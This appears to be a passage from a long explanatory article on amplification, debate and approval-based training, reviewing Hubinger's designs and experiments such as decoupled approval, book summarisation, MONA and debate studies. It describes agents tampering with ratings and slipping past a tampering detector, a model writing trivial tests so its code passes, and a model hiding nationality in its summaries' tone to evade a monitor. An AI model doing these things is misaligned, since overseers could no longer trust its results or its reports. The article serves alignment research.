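If λ goes to zero, only imitation and the catastrophe penalty remain, and the limit is HCH. In the network example, training that started with λ = 2 would favour the unusual plan until λ fell below 1.25, and the conventional plan after that. If the imitation term goes to zero instead, the limit is whatever behaviour does best in the environment. Hubinger expected that developers would usually want to anneal towards imitation, because HCH is much easier to understand than the limit of reinforcement learning.

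The reward could still speed up training before it fades. Hubinger thought it could provide a much richer signal than imitation alone, though it would require running the environment, and could train M directly on long tasks where it is hard to tell which action led to success. Imitation would help by giving feedback on answers when rewards are rare. But he was unsure what would happen to the learned behaviour after the reward was gone. Learning from the reward first would help only if success in the environment correlated closely with imitating HCH well.

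Annealing towards imitation also fits poorly with Hubinger's reason for adding a reward. If M can't imitate perfectly, it won't reach HCH when the reward fades. It will be left with the imitation signal, which favours knocking the blocks over. To prevent this, the reward would need to keep some weight until the end of training, and the argument that the limit is HCH would no longer apply.

Imitation can also be used as a constraint, so that M maximises the reward only among answers within a fixed distance of the target. With a maximum imitation loss of 0.3, M must choose the conventional plan however well the unusual one performs. A weight does not guarantee this. At λ = 1.2, M chooses the conventional plan when the unusual one earns a reward of 0.9, but would switch if it earned 0.95.

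In the limit, the constrained model is the highest-scoring model within the permitted distance of HCH. According to Hubinger, its safety depends on the distance measure and on whether small departures from HCH are harmless. "Isolate the router" and "Don't isolate the router" are opposite instructions that differ by one word, so a measure that counted changed words would treat them as nearly the same. The constraint might make the model better at working with people than one trained only with reinforcement learning, or rule out every strategy that does well in the environment.

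In practice, developers could only measure the distance from Amp(M), which changes as M changes, so small permitted departures in each round could add up to a large one. William_S warned that a series of reinforcement-learning updates might make a system behave very differently from the people who gave the original demonstrations. Measuring distance from a fixed model would prevent this, and developers of current language models often penalize that distance. But amplification relies on Amp(M) improving, and a tight limit on distance from a fixed starting point would limit how much M could improve.

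William_S also suggested combining the two signals by using them on different questions. In an Atari game, M could learn which action to take by maximising its own estimate of how good each action is. It could learn to make that estimate by imitating an amplified reasoner, who first asks for the most useful information about the action's consequences. M could learn to provide that information by maximising a rating of its usefulness. Better information would improve the estimates, which would improve the actions. The rewards here are the overseer's judgements, not the game score.

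He was most optimistic about the capabilities of mixed systems like this. M may learn faster by imitation when it has good human examples to start from, because it doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. It may learn faster by reinforcement learning when the examples are poor or hard to copy exactly.

### Debate as the environment

Hubinger had worked out one version of the single-model design in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (February 2020). The environment is a debate, and the debaters are copies of Amp(M), not of M. Training on one question goes like this:

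1. Amp(M) gives an argument, which should include the answer it supports.
2. The argument joins the transcript, along with a record of how Amp(M) produced it. Transparency tools can later inspect this record.
3. Amp(M) judges whether the argument is a sufficient answer in context. If it isn't, Amp(M) gives the next argument.
4. When the debate ends, the overseer decides whether the even-numbered arguments, counting from zero, were more helpful than the odd-numbered ones.
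5. The developers train M on a reward of 1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side, together with the imitation loss and the catastrophe penalty.

In the holiday debate from Irving and colleagues, arguments 0 and 2 would support Alaska, and arguments 1 and 3 would support Bali. If the overseer finds the arguments for Bali more helpful, the odd side gets 1 and the even side gets −1.

Developers can also adjust the mixture by changing the length of the debate. If every debate stops after argument 0, Hubinger said, the procedure reduces to imitative amplification. Longer debates bring it closer to ordinary debate. He liked that debates would automatically be short when amplification worked well and longer when it didn't. To reach HCH in the limit, developers could anneal the reward away or make the debates stop immediately.

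Commenters on *Synthesizing amplification and debate* doubted that the reward would produce a debate. Shah pointed out that the argument for honest debate concerns the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. In Hubinger's version, each argument passes through a human who isn't trying to win, which can change M's best strategy.

In Shah's example, a human plays rock-paper-scissors on M's advice. The human dislikes paper and, when M recommends it, plays rock instead a third of the time. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. For the human to do this, M has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. M's best advice therefore differs from what Amp(M) should play, and the imitation loss penalises the difference.

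Imitation alone would make the human's bias worse. If M recommended each move equally often, the human would play paper 22% of the time. If M then copied that rate in its recommendations, the human would play paper only 15% of the time. With repeated imitation, the human would eventually stop playing paper.

Hubinger was not very worried, because he mostly wanted the process to end at amplification rather than debate. He also expected that M and Amp(M) would usually become nearly identical, in which case annealing towards debate would recover debate's equilibrium. Shah had suggested that the problem might not arise with a human trustworthy enough for amplification. This is plausible for crude biases like an aversion to paper, but subtler biases are harder to rule out.

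Another commenter doubted that M would learn to argue against itself on odd and even turns. If a right answer would convince the judge, training rewards M for giving it on any turn, so both sides learn to give it. The commenter also noted that a debate continues until Amp(M) is satisfied, which might never happen while M is weak.

The stopping rule is a problem when argument 0 is convincing but wrong, because Amp(M) accepts it and the debate ends before the odd side can object. If the even side wins by default, M earns a reward for satisfying the overseer with a single answer, which is close to approval-based amplification. Developers could require at least one reply before a debate can end, but Hubinger's shortest debates would then no longer be pure amplification.

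Later work on debate has given the two sides different jobs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, has Alice propose a solution and Bob attack it as forcefully as possible, whether or not it is correct. Bob is allowed to lie because the researchers care only whether Alice's first turn is correct and aligned. Bob's assigned role directly addresses the worry about odd and even turns, but the method does not train a model to imitate Amp(M).

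### A separate agent that is never deployed

The two-model design keeps the environment's reward away from M. An agent, which Hubinger calls π, learns to act in the environment, while M learns to explain π to a human. The losses are:

| Model | Training objectives | After training |
|---|---|---|
| π | Earn a high reward; reduce the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) estimates for π | Discarded |
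| M | Imitate Amp(M); help Amp(M) predict π's actions and the environment's responses; reduce the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) estimates for M | Deployed |

Suppose π is defending the simulated network and is about to disconnect a server that looks healthy. The human asks M what π will do and why. M explains that a certain pattern of traffic usually comes before an attack, and the human gives a 90% probability to π disconnecting the server. If the prediction loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, it is 0.11. Without M's explanation, the human might have given the action only 20%, for a loss of 1.61, and training rewards M for reducing the loss.

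Hubinger wanted M to tell the human everything needed to understand π and match its performance. M would then have π's skill, and people could use that skill without running π. But the prediction loss doesn't require the human to understand π. M could say only "π will disconnect the server", and a human who believed it would predict just as well as one who understood why. Such statements might be enough to copy π's actions in familiar situations, but they wouldn't help the human predict its behavior in new ones.

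Since the developers deploy only M, outer alignment depends only on M's objectives. Annealing towards imitation again gives HCH in the limit. Hubinger argued that annealing might not be necessary. If HCH could fully predict π and the environment, it would do as well as possible on both the imitation loss and the prediction loss, so the two would not conflict. Training should then lead to HCH as long as imitation keeps some weight. This condition is demanding because a superhuman agent might act on patterns that no tree of humans could work out. M would then have to trade off imitation against prediction, as in the example with two network plans.

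The prediction loss also helps with safety because it gives M no incentive to plan ahead. Overseers should therefore be able to check M for myopia, which is harder when M is trained on a multi-step reward. Hubinger worried that a myopic M might have trouble predicting an agent that plans far ahead.

The agent itself could be dangerous before the developers discard it. Hubinger described two ways in which a capable, deceptive π could cause harm during training:

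- It could choose its actions to influence what M learns. M would carry that influence into deployment after π was gone.
- It could break out of its sandbox and act directly on the outside world.

Amp(M) therefore has to use transparency tools to predict whether and when π will do something catastrophic. M's training should help, since M is learning to make π predictable. But M has to keep up with π throughout training. If π improves faster, the overseer will understand π less as π becomes more capable.

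Commenters on *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* were already disputing whether M can keep up without using too much compute. The post's author asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, would have been nearly as good if it had also learned to answer questions. Christiano split this into two questions. The first was whether a model that both plays and answers questions needs to be only slightly larger than one that just plays. He called this a key premise of the whole project and thought it reasonably likely, because the model only has to answer questions about things it already knows. The second was whether joint training could find such a model with only slightly more training time, and he thought it probably could.

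Hubinger's version may take more resources to train because it uses two models, whereas Christiano's estimate was for one model doing both jobs. But developers can train π with few restrictions. Hubinger compared teaching M to predict π to ordinary distillation, which he noted was already fairly practical in 2020. However, M also has to imitate Amp(M) and pass its knowledge through a human.

### Choices left to the developers

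Both designs are outlines, and a developer would have to settle at least four things before training could begin.

The choice of environment matters most. Hubinger suggested language modelling and tasks based on human approval, such as debate, because success in them might correlate closely with imitating HCH. These are also the tasks where the reward adds least to what imitation and approval already offer. The reward from a game or a simulated network would add more, but HCH might never behave like the winning strategy. Annealing would then remove much of what M had learned.

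*Synthesizing amplification and debate* also leaves the distance measure open, specifying only that it measures distance between pieces of natural language. The choice of measure determines which errors M makes when it can't imitate perfectly, and how much freedom a constraint gives it.

The loss weights have no natural values. In the network example, the switch at λ = 1.25 depends on the units of the reward. If the environment awarded twice as many points for the same results, the switch would happen at λ = 0.625. Developers would have to find workable weights by experiment, and a weight that worked on easy questions might let the reward dominate on harder ones.

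The annealing schedule may matter most for safety. M learns little from the reward if it fades too early, but if it fades late, M may already have learned to plan ahead and hide its own objectives, which the imitation loss would not reveal. In this respect, annealing from reward to imitation is a gradual form of the plan that *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* warned about, in which developers train a capable agent first and make it safe afterwards. But annealing applies imitation and the catastrophe penalty from the start, so its safety depends on whether the overseer can detect deception while the reward is still strong.

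## Experiments on parts of the amplification proposals

Several experiments have tested parts of approval-based amplification and the two designs that combine amplification with reinforcement learning. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried an amplified overseer on puzzles, approval as a training signal in a simulated world, and both together on summarising novels. The most relevant recent work is MONA, a Google DeepMind method from 2025 that trains a model one step at a time on an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be.

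### Amplification without people

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles. M was a small Transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, and it answered questions about a long list of facts it was given. A hand-written algorithm took the human's place. It could split a question, pass the parts to M and look up single facts.

In one puzzle, the facts describe a way of rearranging 64 items, and the question is where an item ends up after k rearrangements. The algorithm halves k. To find where an item is after 12 rearrangements, it queries M for the item's position after 6, then for where an item in that position would be after 6 more. When k is 2 or 3, it can look up the answer without using M. Once M has learned those cases, the algorithm can use it for 4 to 7, then for 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

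In the puzzle about finding the shortest path through a network, by contrast, the sub-questions don't always get smaller. The algorithm queries M for the first point on the path, which is the original question. It then gets a second suggestion, either from M or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination by M's estimate. The answer can therefore improve a little each time, as long as M's distance estimates are improving too.

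M learned to solve all five puzzles. It needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained directly on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. A second network learned to imitate how the algorithm split questions and generated most of the training data.

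If people had done the splitting, this saving would have mattered a great deal for training competitiveness. However, Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the puzzles did not show whether people can split up real tasks, and they expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. The hand-written algorithm also never made a mistake or accepted a persuasive wrong answer.

Richard Möhn, whose work Christiano funded, wanted to find out what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. An answer for k between 32 and 63 depends on 31 splitting decisions. If the overseer got 1% of them wrong, independently, and distillation removed none of the errors, about 27% of the answers would be wrong. But M might learn the general rule from the 99% of decisions that were right and not reproduce the mistakes, in which case distillation would remove errors.

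Möhn and William Saunders got the 2018 code running again, and Möhn added a way to make the overseer fail at a chosen rate. Möhn then reported first experiments with a tiny supervised model. The next step was to replace supervised learning with reinforcement learning, which would have been close to a small-scale test of approval-based amplification, but Möhn left alignment research in 2020 before this was done.

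### Decoupled approval

An agent that learns from ratings may find a way to change the ratings without doing what the rater wants. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues call this tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Their solution builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query. Training then changes the probability of the query according to its rating.

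Suppose the agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action is being rated. If the overseer rates the action the agent takes, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the action being rated is chosen independently of the action the agent takes, and the agent tampers half the time. Working is then rated 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and tampering 0 + 5 = 5. Working's average rating is 1 higher however often the agent tampers.

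The general argument is short. If δ(k) is the true rating of query k, p(k) is its probability and c is whatever the action taken adds to the rating, then the average update is:

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log p(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log p(k)]

The term with c disappears because c is independent of k and the average of ∇ log p(k) is zero.

This proof requires tampering to shift all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues considered that too strong an assumption for many real situations, because some actions may specifically raise their own ratings. Hacking Hugh is an example, because a hacked Hugh approves of hacking. Decoupling gives the two options the same average ratings that Arthur calculated, so an agent that already hacked Hugh more than about 44% of the time would learn to hack him more often.

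The experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The ratings reach the agent through pairs of blocks, with the distance between the blocks encoding the number, and the agent can push the blocks around. No person took part. A network that had already learned the task from tamper-proof rewards supplied the approval, and it made no attempt to discourage tampering. The table shows how often the agents tampered and how much true reward they collected:

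| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with tamper-proof rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

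Optimising each step for approval alone produced most of the improvement. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the rate fell to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

Of these experiments, the penalty for detected tampering came closest to Hubinger's catastrophe penalty. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples and ended an episode whenever it fired. The detector fired in 98% of episodes for an agent trained without it. An agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes tampered without setting off the detector. Hubinger had worried that a penalty might teach a model to pass inspection without being safe, which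 happened here. However, his overseer would examine the model's internals and improve during training, while this detector was fixed and used only the agent's behaviour.

Decoupling would help less with approval-based amplification, because the main worry there is an answer that misleads the human who reads it, and the human has to read a query to rate it.

### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, came closer to the 2020 designs than any earlier researchers. They trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, using feedback from people who mostly hadn't read the novels.

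A program cuts the book into passages and M summarises each one. The program then joins several summaries and M summarises the result, and this repeats until one summary covers the whole book. A person judging one of the later summaries reads the earlier summaries instead of the book, so M's work helps the overseer. Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

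M first learned to imitate summaries that people had written. People then compared pairs of M's own summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning trained M to score well on the reward model without drifting too far from the imitator. The researchers repeated these steps with newer versions of M. Each summary was a separate episode, and no reward passed from one to another, so training gave M no incentive to write an early summary in a way that would make a later one easier to get approved.

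For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. The method did make supervision affordable, because feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

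The experiment also provides evidence on whether judging is easier than producing, one of the main arguments for approval over imitation. People took a third as long to compare two summaries of a passage as to write one. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries, although people spent a third less time producing its training data. With half as much data, the two methods produced equally good summaries. Approval therefore made better use of people's time, and its advantage grew once M could write reasonable summaries.

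The results for amplification itself were less encouraging. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. Given only that passage, M summarized it as a proposal of marriage. People judged each later summary only against the earlier summaries M had been given, so they could not have caught the mistake. Such errors accumulated, and summaries of whole books were rated lower than those from any single step.

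Training on all levels of the process also brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and one combined summary of them did about as well, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues left out the final distillation, which would have trained a single model to summarize a book directly, because that model would have had to read far more text at once than GPT-3 could.

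### How MONA works

Nearly five years after Hubinger's overview, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested approval combined with per-step myopia on language models. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended approval against Richard Ngo's objections in 2020.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. The overseer may not be able to recognise the strategy as undesired, so the usual remedy of noticing bad behaviour and correcting the reward can't be relied on. The two training objectives are:

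- Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the action with the highest immediate reward + expected later rewards.
- MONA: choose the action with the highest immediate reward + approval.

Here approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Ngo had objected to this requirement, but it stops the model from learning plans whose value the overseer can't see.

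The training procedure changes only slightly. Developers let the model work through a whole task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on every step as if it were a separate episode.

Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. The overseer checks only that the tests are correct, and gives 0.9 to both an easy set and a thorough one. The model's program would pass all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, easy tests lead to a total reward of 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and thorough tests to 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both choices get a reward of 0.9 for the first step, so training doesn't favour the easy tests.

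### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which reward hacking was possible, and gave both training methods exactly the same rewards in each.

The first was a version of the programming example. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, was told to be "a bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. Another copy of Gemini checked whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating openly. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Overall, the MONA model earned less of the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

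In the second environment, Gemini summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The data were invented and biased so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while a rule based on the applicant's income and expenses was right 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

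The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor. The ordinary model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the same finances more negatively for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. Switching the nationality labels greatly reduced its score but did not change the MONA model's score.

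In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still encoded nationality in the tone, so the monitor was not what drove it to hide this information. The researchers suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The developers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can earn almost twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Here the approval came from a formula based on a policy that behaves as intended.

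This environment was simple enough for the experiment to vary how many steps ahead the agent optimises. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, and agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task reliably, but it still performed well without cheating over a range of steps. In another test, an agent that always blocked the camera learned to stop when trained with MONA. The method therefore changes what training rewards, rather than just making the agent less likely to discover the cheat.

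These are good demonstrations of the mechanism, but they show little about how often the problem would arise elsewhere, because the environments were designed to produce it. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an environment in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to collude. The bidders tried various ways of colluding but always went back to competing, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

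### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained quickly learned to sway the frozen model through the summary's tone, and nationality influenced the decisions again. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and bases each step's approval on it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

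Asking a better forecaster for help can cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to rate the summaries, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

An amplified overseer could make this mistake too. If the human asks M whether a plan will score well, a capable M may correctly say yes because it has recognised a trick. If the human asks for reasons and approves only plans that make sense, the human is less likely to reward tricks but has to do more of the work. Farquhar and colleagues used something like the second approach in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. They think it is safer still to approve only steps that the overseer could personally build on to finish the task, but this restricts the model more.

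### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

MONA will almost always earn less of the reward it is trained on than ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimises the total directly. This is a real loss only if the reward measures what people want. In the programming environment it didn't, and MONA produced the better programmer. In Go, the reward does measure what people want, so earning less of it is a real loss. AlphaGo's "Move 37" looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found it, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

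MONA can still surpass its overseer. Suppose the approval is the total future reward that an expert would earn by taking over after the model's action. If the expert's usual move leads to a total of 5 and a different move leads to 7, MONA picks the different move, while an imitator would copy the usual one. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with this kind of approval, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every position. It plays perfectly if the approval is based on perfect play.

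MONA was developed for future systems whose strategies people may not understand. Its creators did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. The experiments in three environments did not measure how much performance MONA would lose on a realistic task with a trustworthy reward, so its competitiveness is largely unknown.

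MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues' analysis of incentives confirms that a MONA model still gains by influencing the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. Hubinger saw the same weakness in approval-based amplification, where a whole answer is one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect, provided developers keep the steps small enough to judge.

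### Replacing the ideal overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a formula with the intended behaviour built in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the formula with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to reward hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two.

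Heath first checked DeepMind's released data from the original neural-network runs, in which ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% and MONA with 0.0%. This confirms the published comparison but isn't an independent replication of those runs. The new results were:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (DeepMind's data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
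| MONA with ideal approval (DeepMind's data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval didn't cheat, but it rarely did the task either. Heath pointed out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 steps, about 30 episodes of the maximum length, compared with around a million in the original experiment. Most settings had only one run. It's therefore impossible to tell whether longer training would have produced a competent agent or a cheating one.

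The second classifier needs examples that someone has labelled as reward hacking, but MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise reward hacking. A more relevant test would use approval learned from people's judgements of whether each step looks useful.

### Components tested so far

The table shows which main components of the 2020 designs each experiment included. The book experiment included the most, but no experiment had a catastrophe penalty based on an amplified overseer's inspection of the model.

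| Experiment | Amplified overseer | Approval signal | Repeated rounds | Reinforcement learning | Catastrophe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, puzzles | Yes, with an algorithm in place of the human | No, imitation | Yes | No | No |
| Möhn and Saunders, puzzles | Yes, with an algorithm that could fail | No, imitation | Yes | Planned | No |
| Uesato and colleagues, apple collecting | No | Yes, from a trained network | No | Yes | Only a tampering detector, in a comparison run |
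| Wu and colleagues, book summaries | Yes, people reading M's earlier summaries | Yes, from human comparisons | Yes | Yes, after imitation | No |
| Farquhar and colleagues, MONA | No | Yes, from a fixed model or a formula | No | Yes, one step at a time | No |
| Heath, MONA with learned approval | No | Yes, from classifiers | No | Yes, over short horizons | Only a lower rating for predicted reward hacking |

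## Why none of the designs was built

Nobody seems to have published a reason for not building market making, approval-based amplification or the two designs that add reinforcement learning. Ought explained why it stopped its experiments on dividing up questions, and Hubinger and Christiano both made relevant remarks. The rest has to be inferred from who tested what, and when.

The designs may have gone unbuilt because testing them would have cost too much, because their descriptions were too vague to train a model from, because the people who cared about them moved on to other work, or because developers adopted the useful parts under other names. More than one of these explanations may be true.

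Christiano wrote that he and Geoffrey Irving considered debate nearly equivalent to amplification, in that probably both would work or neither would. Debate also has many of the same drawbacks as the four designs, yet researchers have kept testing it. So a reason that applies equally to debate isn't enough to explain why the four designs were neglected.

### Cost

If cost was the main obstacle, researchers would probably have complained about it, and would have returned to the designs once language models could do the work of paid people.

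Building these designs in 2020 would have taken a lot of human time. Amp(M) includes a human, so a person has to spend time on every answer M imitates and on every rating. Ought's experiments show how quickly this time adds up. Ought (2018) was building two web apps: Mosaic, in which people answered questions by asking sub-questions, and Relay, which let them split up a task however they liked. By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants working over 150 hours a week. It had also switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of an expert's work.

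In an experiment that Ought (2020) published in January, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

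Judges who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With two levels of argument, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%). Of the 11 claims it accepted, 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought had chosen the cut-offs after seeing the judgements, and two other choices of cut-offs gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

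One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, but the second expert could reply only with short quotations, and no short quotation made this clear.

The 49 two-level arguments took 1,552 judgements, or about 32 for each one-sentence claim about a single-page review. At the same rate of 7.5 judgements per step, an argument with 1,000 steps would take 7,500. A human-only experiment large enough to resemble HCH was never realistic. One commenter pointed out that amplification might work even if no human-only experiment could ever demonstrate it, such as one where people with limited time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they haven't read.

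Still, a lack of money does not seem to be what stopped Ought. *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333 from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had also supported Ought in November 2019. When Ought looked back in August 2022, it gave methodological reasons. Choosing the right task had "felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism". When an experiment failed, Ought found it hard to tell whether the task was badly chosen or dividing up the work didn't help. The findings also seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task, so they were unlikely to hold in real use.

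Ought had tried to replace people with models as well. In 2019 it was exploring whether language models could split up questions, and had reached 30% accuracy on a dataset of complex web questions. That year, researchers connected with Ought also outlined three machine-learning projects on amplification:

- The first would test on high-school mathematics whether learning to break problems down beats ordinary supervised learning.
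- The second would train networks on the internal steps of conventional computer programs.
- The third would let a network spend more computation on some inputs than on others, to see whether this made amplification more robust and efficient.

They wanted to encourage other people to work on amplification, and were not working on the projects themselves as of June 2019.

Language models have since become good enough to replace many of the people needed for tests. A 2026 study of debate used 507 judgements from humans and more than 75,000 from models. Tests of debate became more common, but market making got only two small tests with untrained models, which suggests that cost was not the obstacle.

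Cost can't explain why researchers preferred debate to market making, because both need roughly the same things, namely two roles and one judgement per transcript. Debate isn't cheap either. Arcadia Alignment approximated the effect of debate training by sampling many arguments and favouring the ones that won, which took 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $500 for each question.

Approval-based amplification probably takes fewer resources than debate, because M gives one answer and gets one rating. Researchers have also come closer to building it than any of the other designs, in the experiment on summarising books. Resource demands better explain why the two designs that add reinforcement learning were not built. Both need an environment, a human-assisted answer to imitate and an overseer all at once, and one also needs a second agent. But nobody seems to have estimated the resources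 either would take.

### What the debate experiments found

Researchers kept working on debate even though the evidence for it was mixed. In the first experiments, short debates failed to improve judges' accuracy. In later ones, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer, on every task when the consultant's answer was chosen at random. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

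That study used untrained debaters because the researchers thought it sensible to test debate without training before using it as a training method. Debate was therefore easy to study in stages, since anyone with access to a few models could measure whether it improved a judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then showed for the first time that training the debaters could make the judge more accurate. An earlier attempt had found no significant increase.

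By 2026 the question had become when debate helps a weak judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem. A critic, which was another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped on three of five pairings of debater and judge. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying wrong ones:

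| Task | Debater / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
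| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate beat consultancy on five of the eight pairings. Part of that advantage comes from consultancy misleading the judge. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well with only the solution as with a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge did better with only the solution.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They acknowledged that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference.

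Even where debate helped, the judge often seemed to be following the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A commenter objected that the experiment tested an elaborate grader rather than adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The researchers agreed that their debates weren't adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of debate.

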